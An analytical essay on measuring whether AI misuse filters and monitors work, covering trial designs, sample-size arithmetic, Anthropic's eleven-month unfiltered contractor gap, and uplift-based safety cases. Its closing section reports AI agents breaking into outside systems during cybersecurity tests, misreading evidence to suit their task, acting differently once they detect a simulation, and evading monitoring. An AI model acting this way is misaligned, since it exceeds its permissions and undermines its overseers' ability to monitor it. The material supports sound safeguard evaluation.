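| Staggered rollout | Gives the filter to groups of customers or countries in random order | Its effect on groups that have it, compared with groups still waiting |
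| Threshold comparison | Follows users who scored just above or just below the blocking threshold | The effect of a block on borderline cases |
| Shadow mode | Follows the users whom the filter would have blocked | What those users do when nothing stops them |

Every design except shadow mode needs an outcome that the company measures the same way in both groups. Fraud reports from banks would work, but the filter's own flags would not. Reviewers' verdicts would also work if the reviewers check random samples from both groups without knowing which group each sample came from.

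A staggered rollout suits a filter that the company intends to give everyone. Suppose customers in one region get it in March, and confirmed fraud cases there fall from 200 in February to 150 in April. In regions still waiting, cases fall from 200 to 180. Subtracting that fall of 20 from the first region's fall of 50 gives an estimated effect of 30 fewer cases. Drawing the order at random matters because, if the company starts with its worst-hit region, cases there will tend to fall even without the filter, through regression to the mean. A new model released halfway through could also distort the result if it reaches some regions first.

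A company can make a threshold comparison without an experiment, using only records of scores, blocks and what users did next. The comparison fails if users can control their scores. An attacker who rewords a request until it gets through will end up just below the threshold, so users there will be more persistent than those just above it. To reduce this problem, the company can use each user's first borderline request, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with comments. It should also check whether unusually many requests score just below the threshold.

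Shadow mode shows how much harm follows the requests that a filter would have blocked. This estimates the most harm the filter could directly prevent. The company has to start blocking to learn how much of that benefit remains after blocked users reword their requests or go elsewhere.

Accidents sometimes create a comparison too, as when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters failed to run on its contractors' traffic. But the unfiltered group in such cases isn't randomly selected.

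### What would spoil the comparison

Users with several accounts can make a filter appear to work when it prevents no scams. Suppose 1,000 scammers each have two accounts, one with the filter and one without, and each carries out one scam. If they all use their unfiltered accounts, the company will count 1,000 scams in the unfiltered group and none in the filtered group. It will conclude that the filter stops every scam, although there would also have been 1,000 scams without it.

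The company can reduce this error by putting accounts that share a phone number, payment card or device into the same group. It can also assign whole businesses, so that colleagues don't end up on different settings. Assigning users in clusters requires a larger trial, because users in the same business tend to behave alike. The required number of users grows by a factor of

1 + (users per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters.

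With 1,000 users per business and a correlation of only 0.001, the trial needs about twice as many users.

Spillover can also hide a real effect. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Contagious Accountability*, randomly chose the shifts on which police officers at seven sites wore body cameras. Complaints against the police fell by 93% compared with the year before, but there was no significant difference between shifts with cameras and shifts without. The researchers think officers carried their camera habits over to the other shifts. Something else could also have reduced complaints on all shifts, and the trial's results fit both explanations. In a filter trial, a scammer who gets a warning on one account might become more cautious on all of them, which would make the filter look weaker than it is.

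A filter's measured effect can change over time because attackers adapt. For example, a filter may work well for two weeks, until attackers share a phrase that gets past it. The company should therefore report the effect week by week and keep a small comparison group after launch. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed users for at most 28 days, which may be too short to detect adaptation.

The trial can also help attackers, who can open several accounts to get one without a filter. If half of all accounts have no filter, a scammer who opens five has a 97% chance of getting at least one unfiltered account. The chance falls to about 5% if only 1% of accounts are unfiltered.

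### How many users a trial needs

For a rare outcome, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the share of users who cause the harm without the filter and p₂ is the share with it. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is none.

Suppose 1 user in 100,000 commits fraud, and the company wants to know whether its filter halves that number. The calculation is 7.85 × 0.000015 ÷ 0.000005², which gives about 4.7 million users in each group. The company would expect about 47 cases of fraud without the filter and 24 with it. Smaller effects and rarer harms require much larger groups:

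| Share of users who cause the harm | To detect a 50% reduction | To detect a 20% reduction | To detect a 10% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 350,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 3.5 million | 15 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 35 million | 150 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 350 million | 1.5 billion |

Even these numbers are underestimates. If the company learns of only half the frauds, it needs twice as many users. If spillover makes a 50% reduction look like 25%, it needs 22 million users per group instead of 4.7 million.

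A company can follow far fewer people in a trial by randomising only the users its classifier flags, much as Prichard and colleagues randomised only the visitors who clicked. Suppose the classifier flags 0.1% of users, including 80% of the fraudsters, and 0.8% of flagged users are fraudsters. The filter can affect only users it flags, so halving fraud across all users means reducing that share to 0.3%. Detecting this reduction takes about 3,400 flagged users per group. The company still has to screen 3.4 million users to fill each group, but it has to follow and investigate only about 7,000 people in total, instead of 9.4 million. This design doesn't measure any deterrent effect on people who never trigger a flag.

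### When a company may withhold a filter

A control group without a filter will do some harm that the filter would have prevented. In the fraud example, the trial would allow about 24 extra frauds if the filter works as hoped. At $2,000 each, the losses would total about $47,000, which the company could set aside to repay victims. False alarms from a filter used by hundreds of millions of people may well cost more than that, so finding out whether the filter works could justify the trial's losses.

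An experiment that turns off a filter for some users can endanger people who haven't agreed to take part. Patients in a drug trial accept a risk to themselves, but the victim of a scam may never have used the company's product. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite this kind of harm as a reason to study existing thresholds instead of randomly exempting users from moderation. Mohler and colleagues similarly ruled out a control group with no policing and compared two ways of directing patrols.

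The answer depends mostly on how severe the harm is and whether the company can undo it:

| Harm | Could a random group go without the filter? | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and mild insults | Usually | Any of the four designs |
| Small-scale fraud | Perhaps, in a short trial with refunds and a limit on losses | Random choice of which flags to review first |
| Child sexual abuse material | No | Block everyone and show a random half an extra warning |
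| Biological weapons | No | Compare the false alarms that different settings cause |

A company with too few reviewers can create a control group without reviewing fewer flags. The invented company with 1,081 flags a day has time to review only 360, so 721 go unread in any case. It could always review the 200 most urgent flags and choose the other 160 at random from the remaining 881. Comparing those 160 with the 721 unread flags would show what a review achieves, at least for less urgent cases.

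A company can also test a stricter setting against the current one. Nobody loses protection, though the group under the stricter setting will get more false alarms. If more harm occurs under the current setting, the company has a reason to tighten it for everyone.

However, this comparison estimates only the benefit of the extra strictness, which may be much smaller than the benefit of the whole filter. Suppose the current filter has reduced fraud from 10 users in a million to 5, and the stricter one would reduce it to 4. Detecting that difference would take about 71 million users in each group, 15 times as many as a trial comparing the current filter with no filter. A company with fewer users could measure a more common outcome, such as confirmed attempts at fraud, but it would have to assume that fewer attempts mean fewer victims.

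## What did eleven months without a biological-weapons filter show?

Anthropic accidentally withheld a biological-weapons filter from a large group of users, which no company could justify doing deliberately to a random group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the filter had not run on traffic from human-feedback contractors. Outside vendors pay these contractors to talk to Claude and rate its replies, and developers use such ratings to train their models.

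### One setting turned off two safeguards

Anthropic first released models with these blocking classifiers in May 2025. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the contractors' platforms from then until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

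The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It turned off blocking and stopped the system from recording which exchanges the classifiers would have flagged, so none of them reached a reviewer. If logging had stayed on, the classifiers would in effect have run in shadow mode for eleven months, and staff would have had a list of suspicious conversations to check from the first day.

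Anthropic closed the gap in April 2026. No alarm had revealed it, and The Next Web doesn't report what led staff to it. In the same month, an outside tip alerted the company to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it for unassigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, also without the biological filter. Investigating the key may have led staff to the larger gap, but that is a guess.

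Counting flags could have exposed the missing filter much sooner. Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of live traffic in shadow mode. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, or about 200 a day. Contractors' traffic differs from the public's, but some of these contractors were red-teamers whose job was to ask for dangerous material. Zero flags a day from their platforms should have looked wrong within a week.

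### What the review found

Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people had sent during the eleven months, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms | 757 |
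| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse. A handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve ordinary research or a weapon.

The red-teaming transcripts deserve more attention than they got. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Their questions would look like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 flagged, staff left 348 unread, and about 35 of the 378 could be bad even though staff found nothing in the 30.

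### The rule of three

The gap resembles a natural experiment, in which an accident or an outside decision, rather than a researcher, changes what some people receive. Here an accident removed the filter for 50,000 people, and the review found nobody trying to build a weapon. That result limits how high the true rate of such attempts could be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Suppose each person has the same small probability p of misusing the model in this way. The chance that n people include no misusers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because e⁻³ is about 0.05, that happens when np is about 3, so

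upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the rule of three. For 50,000 people, the bound is 3 ÷ 50,000, or 6 in 100,000. If the true rate were higher, a group this large would include at least one misuser more than 95% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the scan missed nothing. If it would catch only some misusers, the group is in effect smaller:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × share of misusers the scan would catch).

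| Share of misusers the scan would catch | Upper bound per 100,000 people | The same rate among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6,000 people |
| 50% | 12 | 12,000 people |
| 10% | 60 | 60,000 people |

If the scan missed half of the misusers, the bound doubles. There could have been four misusers among the contractors, since a scan with a 50% chance of catching each one would miss all four about 6% of the time. The formula also assumes that every misuser is equally easy to catch. If the scan can't recognise some kind of misuse at all, the review sets no limit on how common that kind is.

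The upper bound also depends on how staff judged the dual-use conversations. If one of them was a real attempt, it rises from 6 to about 9.5 in 100,000, assuming a perfect scan.

The formula should use the 50,000 people, not the 133 million exchanges, because it applies only to independent cases, and one contractor's 2,700 exchanges are not independent. Thousands of harmless questions from someone with no interest in weapons don't make the next contractor any less likely to be dangerous. Using the exchanges would give a bound of about 2 in 100 million, which would make the result look far more reassuring than it is.

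### How good was the scan?

Choosing a row of the table requires knowing how much the scan missed. Sonnet 5, a language model, did the scan, and staff read only the transcripts it flagged, so the review has the same verification bias as a classifier's records. The scan covered the messages people sent. If Sonnet 5 didn't also see the replies, it may have missed questions that look innocent on their own, a weakness that led Anthropic to develop its exchange classifier.

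Anthropic could estimate the scan's recall from the red-teaming. The company knows which exercises involved asking contractors to seek biological-weapons help, so those transcripts can serve as planted cases. If the exercises produced 500 transcripts with dangerous requests and Sonnet 5 flagged 350 of them, recall on such requests would be 70%. Real misusers might be harder to catch than paid testers, since they would have more reason to disguise what they wanted.

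As a second check, staff could run the original blocking classifiers over the stored transcripts to see what the filter would have blocked, information that was lost when logging stopped. They could also read a sample of the transcripts that only these classifiers flagged, to look for misuse that Sonnet 5 missed.

No outside body has published such a check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers a different part of the report and is based only on the report itself. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an external review but had not asked for one.

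### Contractors are not the public

Even a perfect scan would measure misuse only among contractors. They have given a vendor their names and bank details, and they know that Anthropic collects what they write. Someone planning an attack would probably rather use an ordinary account, or a model running on their own computer.

Misuse does occur among other users, so the rate of zero among contractors can't be assumed to apply to them. Anthropic's September threat report, which covers part of the same period, includes biological misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

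According to the report, many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less demanding kind of attacker it considers, someone who wants to make an already known weapon. This weak screening made the gap more dangerous. But it also means that the contractors were less carefully selected than Anthropic's own employees would be, so their behaviour is a slightly better guide to the public's.

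The contractors may not have known that the filter was off, either. Anthropic had publicised its biological-weapons classifiers, and anyone who assumed they were running had a reason not to attempt misuse. The accident removed the blocking but probably left most of this deterrence in place. Red-teamers are the most likely exception, because they would have noticed that their requests weren't being blocked.

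### Why finding no misuse doesn't make the filter useless

A filter can avert harm only if someone attempts it. Anthropic turned the filter off for 50,000 people, and if none of these contractors wanted a weapon, a perfect filter would have averted no more harm than a worthless one. So even if nothing happened while the filter was off, that doesn't show that it only inconveniences biologists, as a critic might argue.

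The result was also predictable. If one person in a million would seriously try to use Claude to build a biological weapon, a group of 50,000 has about a 95% chance of including no such person, so we would expect to find none. But among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 100 such people, any of whom could do enormous damage.

Anthropic could test the filter itself by comparing the contractors' conversations before and after it started running in April 2026. This would show how often the filter interrupts legitimate work, but almost nothing about its effect on weapons misuse, because there were so few attempts in either period.

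The eleven months are better evidence against the claim that serious attempts to get biological-weapons help are common. If one user in 1,000 made such an attempt, the contractors would probably have included about 50 such people, and even a scan that caught one in ten would almost certainly have found some of them. Attempts are therefore much rarer than that, unless contractors are far less likely than the public to make them.

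### Anthropic's own conclusion

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It reasons that a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon only through repeated use over weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Short conversations are weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. With about 2,700 exchanges each, many contractors must have returned repeatedly, and someone could spread a long project over dozens of brief conversations. A scan that judges each transcript separately might rate none of them as high risk. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that weeks of use are always necessary. A group may be stuck on only one or two problems, and a single good answer could then help it a great deal.

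Anthropic was less reassured about its own controls. Its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", although the gap was open at the time. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

(The August report separately raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models, also from very low to low. That change followed incidents in cybersecurity tests and had nothing to do with the contractors.)

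Raising the estimate was reasonable even though the review found no misuse. The review covers only what happened in one gap, and the gap's existence is evidence about how reliably Anthropic knows where its filters are running. If Anthropic overlooked 133 million exchanges for eleven months, it may well have overlooked something smaller. thezvi shares this worry and adds that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

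### Coverage matters as much as accuracy

The classifiers' test results, including thousands of hours of red-teaming, were irrelevant to the contractors' traffic because the classifiers weren't running on it. A filter's effectiveness therefore depends on its coverage, the share of harmful attempts that pass through it while it is working:

share of all attempts caught = coverage × recall on covered traffic.

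Suppose a filter has 98% recall and runs on 99% of a company's traffic. If attempts were spread evenly, it would catch about 97% of them. But attackers look for unfiltered routes. If half of all serious attempts go through the remaining 1% of traffic, the filter checks only half of them and catches 49%. Raising recall to 99% would increase that share to only 49.5%, while running the original filter on all traffic would double it to 98%. The earlier formula for harm averted multiplied attempts by recall as if the filter checked every attempt, so it also needs to be multiplied by the share of attempts the filter checks.

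A company can measure the share of its traffic that a filter covers much more easily than the share of attempts it covers. It has to count the requests its models answered and the requests its classifiers scored, then investigate any difference. The two counts should come from separate systems, so that one wrong setting can't hide traffic from both. The essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends comparing counts this way, and argues that turning off blocking should never be able to turn off logging.

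The essay also recommends regularly sending requests that the filter should block. These requests test whether the filter is on, so they can be few and obvious, unlike the ones needed to estimate recall. One forbidden question a day would have exposed the gap in May 2025, but only if someone had sent it through the contractors' platform, since the same test on the public website would have passed every day for eleven months.

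Listing every route to the models is the hard part. Contractors' platforms, exempt customers, stolen keys and internal tools can each have different settings, and no one will count or test a route that is missing from the list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Such controls could turn safeguards on by default for new routes, so that the filter stays on if someone forgets a setting.

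## What can be shown about harms too rare to count?

A filter against biological weapons could run for ten years without an attack whether or not it worked, so even perfect records of attacks would provide very little evidence about whether it helped.

### Ten quiet years

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that the chance of a lone attacker or very small group starting an epidemic is about 0.15% a year. He thinks it would rise to about 1% if AI models could coach many more science graduates through the lab work and the planning, with no further safeguards. Suppose a perfect filter would keep the risk at 0.15% and a useless one would let it reach 1%. The chance of ten years without an attack is then

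perfect filter: (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰ = 98.5%

useless filter: (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ = 90.4%.

Ten quiet years are only 1.09 times as likely with the perfect filter. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that the filter works at 52%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 350 quiet years.

Years without an attack are more informative if the risk without a filter is very high. Righetti's 90% range for the AI-assisted risk goes up to 13% a year, and at that rate the ratio after ten years would be about 4. A decade without an attack would therefore be evidence against the highest risk estimates.

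### From red-team hours to expected deaths

Developers can instead estimate the harm from its causes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how they could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote this one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It covers a hypothetical model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the model with its safeguards adds less expected harm per year than a set threshold.

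Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long each person takes to get answers to one request, two requests and so on. Graders compare each answer with what the unprotected model would have given.

Real bans would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account. The developer then adds the time needed to open a new account, which a separate team measures by trying to get past the identity checks.

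An uplift model converts these times into harm. It assumes that safeguards delay attackers without making the eventual help any worse:

chance of success after (r ÷ Q + E) days with safeguards = chance of success after r ÷ Q days without them.

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker would send to an unprotected model each day, and E is the total time spent evading safeguards. A project with 60 requests at two a day takes 30 days without safeguards. If evading safeguards adds half a day to each request, the project takes 60 days, and some attackers will give up before then.

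Expected harm per year is

attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success.

The developer calculates this with the safeguarded model and again without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. (The paper's formula for the second case uses the success rate for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

### A small run of the model

The paper doesn't specify values for these inputs, so the ones below are invented:

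| Input | Value | Where a developer would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | Expert judgement |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10,000 | Expert judgement |
| Time attackers will invest | 2 to 8 months | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the model | 0% to 1% | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | 0.5% to 5% | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
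| Requests per day | 2 | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Time to evade safeguards | Half a day per request | Red-team measurements |

With these values, safeguards double the length of every project. An attacker who invests four months gets only as far as one with an unprotected model would get in two:

| Time the attacker will invest | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
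|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 months | 20% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 8 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 1.25% | 0.37% |

Expected deaths per year are 140 without the model, 1,250 with the unprotected model and 370 with safeguards. The unprotected model adds 1,110 deaths a year and the safeguarded one adds 230, so the safeguards avert 880. Most years would still have no deaths, because 370 expected deaths corresponds to roughly a 3.7% chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people.

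"Without the model" should include whatever help attackers could get from other companies' models and open-weight ones.

Clymer and colleagues also propose that the developer keep red-teaming after launch, because someone may publish a new jailbreak. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. They leave open how to handle attacks that need only a few requests or a few days.

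### How much help does an unprotected model give?

Developers can better estimate the chance of success by running uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little lab experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

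Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). In the invented run, the unprotected model makes success about nine times as likely. If the true figure were 2.62, the unprotected model would add about 227 deaths a year instead of 1,110, and a filter could avert at most those 227.

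However, the trial is already out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' chats and lab notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 31 used the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method in their last attempt, leaving 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. Both inexperience and bad advice from the AI models seem to have held people back, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

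Other studies grade written plans, which are quicker to test but further from building a weapon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with little relevant training planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model, and the study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological attacks. In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, access to a model more than doubled scores for biological plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratories. It also recommends separate estimates for different kinds of attacker, because an organised group can pool its skills, unlike a lone novice.

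A study can also be too small to support the conclusion a developer draws from it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3 and had no laboratory stage. Citing the small sample and an outlier, the company wrote that it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. Those limitations are instead reasons to remain unsure whether either model offers material uplift.

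*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence testing instead. Researchers using this method set a limit in advance, such as a fivefold increase in success, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. Hong and colleagues' interval would rule out a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

### What 520 safe replies can prove

Claims based on red-teaming need a large enough sample too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful replies to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public benchmark. How reassuring this is depends on the harm rate, the share of such prompts that would get a harmful reply:

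| True harm rate | Chance of no harmful replies to 520 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Finding no harmful responses to the benchmark's 520 prompts is good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1 in 100, but a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would almost always get the same result. By the rule of three, the developer can claim a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 174. This bound applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark and assumes that the 520 prompts are independent. If they come in groups of ten similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

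Kaur counts a red-teamer's whole campaign as one trial when the red-teamer adapts each attempt to the last, so the 198,000 attempts on Constitutional Classifiers++ amount to far fewer trials. About 183 people actively attacked Anthropic's earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. If each person counts as one independent campaign, up to 1.6% of similar campaigns could still succeed.

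One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a skilled team would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the safeguard is strong rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the developer has to know that the team would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time, which it can check by having the team attack a system known to be weak. Kaur notes that developers rarely report such a test.

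### Outcomes that stand in for harm

Doctors often judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure because strokes take years to appear. Blood pressure is then a surrogate outcome, one that is easier to measure than the outcome that matters. As Kaur points out, a surrogate is useful only if it predicts the real outcome in the population concerned. AI companies could count at least three possible surrogates for rare harms:

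| Surrogate | What must be true for it to indicate less harm | How a company could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to evade safeguards | Attackers run out of time or patience before they finish | Measure how long people caught misusing the model had persisted |
| Attempts abandoned | People who stop don't continue elsewhere or in disguised wording | Match banned users' details with other companies' records |
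| Attackers detected before success | The company catches a larger share of attackers in time to stop them | Stage attacks and record how far each gets before anyone responds |

The most visible improvement is in how long it takes to evade safeguards. The AI Security Institute reports that its experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, though the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

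A 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak may hardly reduce harm, because the jailbreak then works for nearly every request. An attacker with four months to work loses several hours once and then carries on almost as if there were no safeguards. But if the company finds and blocks the jailbreak every day, the attacker loses several hours a day finding a new one, which could double the length of the project. The time to evade safeguards is therefore a useful surrogate for harm reduction only when considered together with how long a jailbreak keeps working.

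The number of attackers detected is a poor surrogate by itself, because it also rises when there are more attackers.

Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for anyone to check directly whether a surrogate predicts them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first showing that a safe test task predicts performance on similar tasks. A company could likewise check whether filters that take longer to evade also reduce the fraud losses that banks record. If so, there would be some support for using evasion time as a surrogate for fraud. Using it for weapons would still assume that people who want to kill thousands give up as easily as people who want money, but the would-be killers may be far more persistent.

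### How far to trust the estimate

Red-teamers may differ from the attackers they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues try to keep the test cautious by having the developer hire skilled testers, pay them for success and let them start with the easiest requests. A typical novice would do worse than these testers, but a large population of attackers may include someone better than any of them who could share a jailbreak with everyone else. The uplift model treats attempts as independent, so it would leave out this effect unless the developer updated the evasion times.

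The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying on. Clymer and colleagues support this partly by noting that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That argument covers only outsiders, but Anthropic's filters failed on its contractors' platforms because of an internal setting. If one attacker in ten in the invented run had an unfiltered route, the deaths added by the model would rise from 230 to 318 a year.

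The number of attackers is a bigger problem. In the invented run, ten attempts a year give 880 deaths averted, but one attempt would give 88 and 100 would give 8,800. If the threshold were 300 added deaths a year, the model would pass with 13 attempts and fail with 14. No red-team exercise can show which number is right. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine security experts estimated how AI would change the inputs to a similar model. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the other inputs.

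Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave estimates broadly similar to his, with a median AI-assisted risk of 0.6% a year. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring because they had read his reasoning. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the same three factors (attempts, chance of success and harm) but do not calculate a figure for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin.

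Capability tests can also miss practical obstacles. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) note that language models were good at writing phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. One industry group recorded a sudden drop in attacks when a free service for registering web addresses closed. Something other than writing the emails was probably limiting scammers.

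Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of a successful biological attack by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of producing a sound plan from 10% to 90%, but an attacker with a sound plan completes the physical stages only once in 100,000 tries. The overall chance rises ninefold, but only from 1 in a million to 9 in a million.

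Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that it is better than no model. Its main benefit is showing which uncertainties matter for which decision. In the invented run, safeguards remove 79% of the deaths that the unprotected model would add, and this share is the same with one attempt a year or 100, and with 1,000 deaths per attack or a million. It stays between 75% and 83% across the mixes of patient and impatient attackers in the table. A company can therefore learn a lot about which of two filters to choose from red-teaming and uplift studies without knowing how many attackers there are, but it needs to estimate that number to decide whether to release the model at all.

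Choosing a cautious value for every input still leaves the estimate uncertain, because the errors multiply. Doubling the attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per attack makes the estimate eight times as large. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. A developer could instead publish a range and a source for each input, so a critic who expects 100 attempts a year rather than ten can rerun the calculation.

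## Can monitors of AI agents be judged in the same way?

An AI agent can do harm that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a real company's systems to finish a test. Its monitor watches the developer's own model, often on the developer's own computers, so the developer has records that police and fraud investigators rarely get. But people often disagree about whether what the agent did was wrong.

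### Replaying an incident

A developer can keep a transcript of everything an agent wrote and did, and rerun the agent from any point in it, with the same or altered information, to see what else might have happened. Researchers can't rerun a Chicago shooting to see what would have happened without the sensors. Anthropic reran the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. One model had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. In most reruns it continued the attack, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

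Anthropic also built simulations based on the incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Detecting a difference that large takes only about 15 runs per group, whereas a trial of a fraud filter needs millions of users. A developer could use the same method to compare runs with and without a monitor, without putting outsiders at risk.

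OpenAI has made a similar comparison for a different safeguard, the software and standing instructions of its public product. Its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during a test when they ran with both, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The weakness of these experiments is that agents may behave differently when they think they are in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems.

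### When is an action misaligned?

Judging whether an agent's action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developer intended, is harder than confirming that a bank customer lost money, because it depends on what the agent had permission to do and what it knew. Anthropic changed its verdict on three incidents within six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. In September, after closer study, the company concluded that the models had also misread evidence in ways that suited their task and had acted recklessly.

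If Anthropic had scored a monitor on how many misaligned actions it caught, the score could have changed between July and September even if the monitor had not. A developer can partly avoid this by scoring the monitor on facts that are easier to establish, such as whether the agent entered a system outside its task.

The base rate also depends heavily on what counts as misbehaviour. Transluce found that agents severely evaded monitoring in around 2% of real coding sessions. At that rate, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 65%. By contrast, Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven runs, which it found again when it searched roughly 481 million transcripts. On those transcripts, the same monitor would raise more than 700,000 false alarms for each of the break-in runs it caught.

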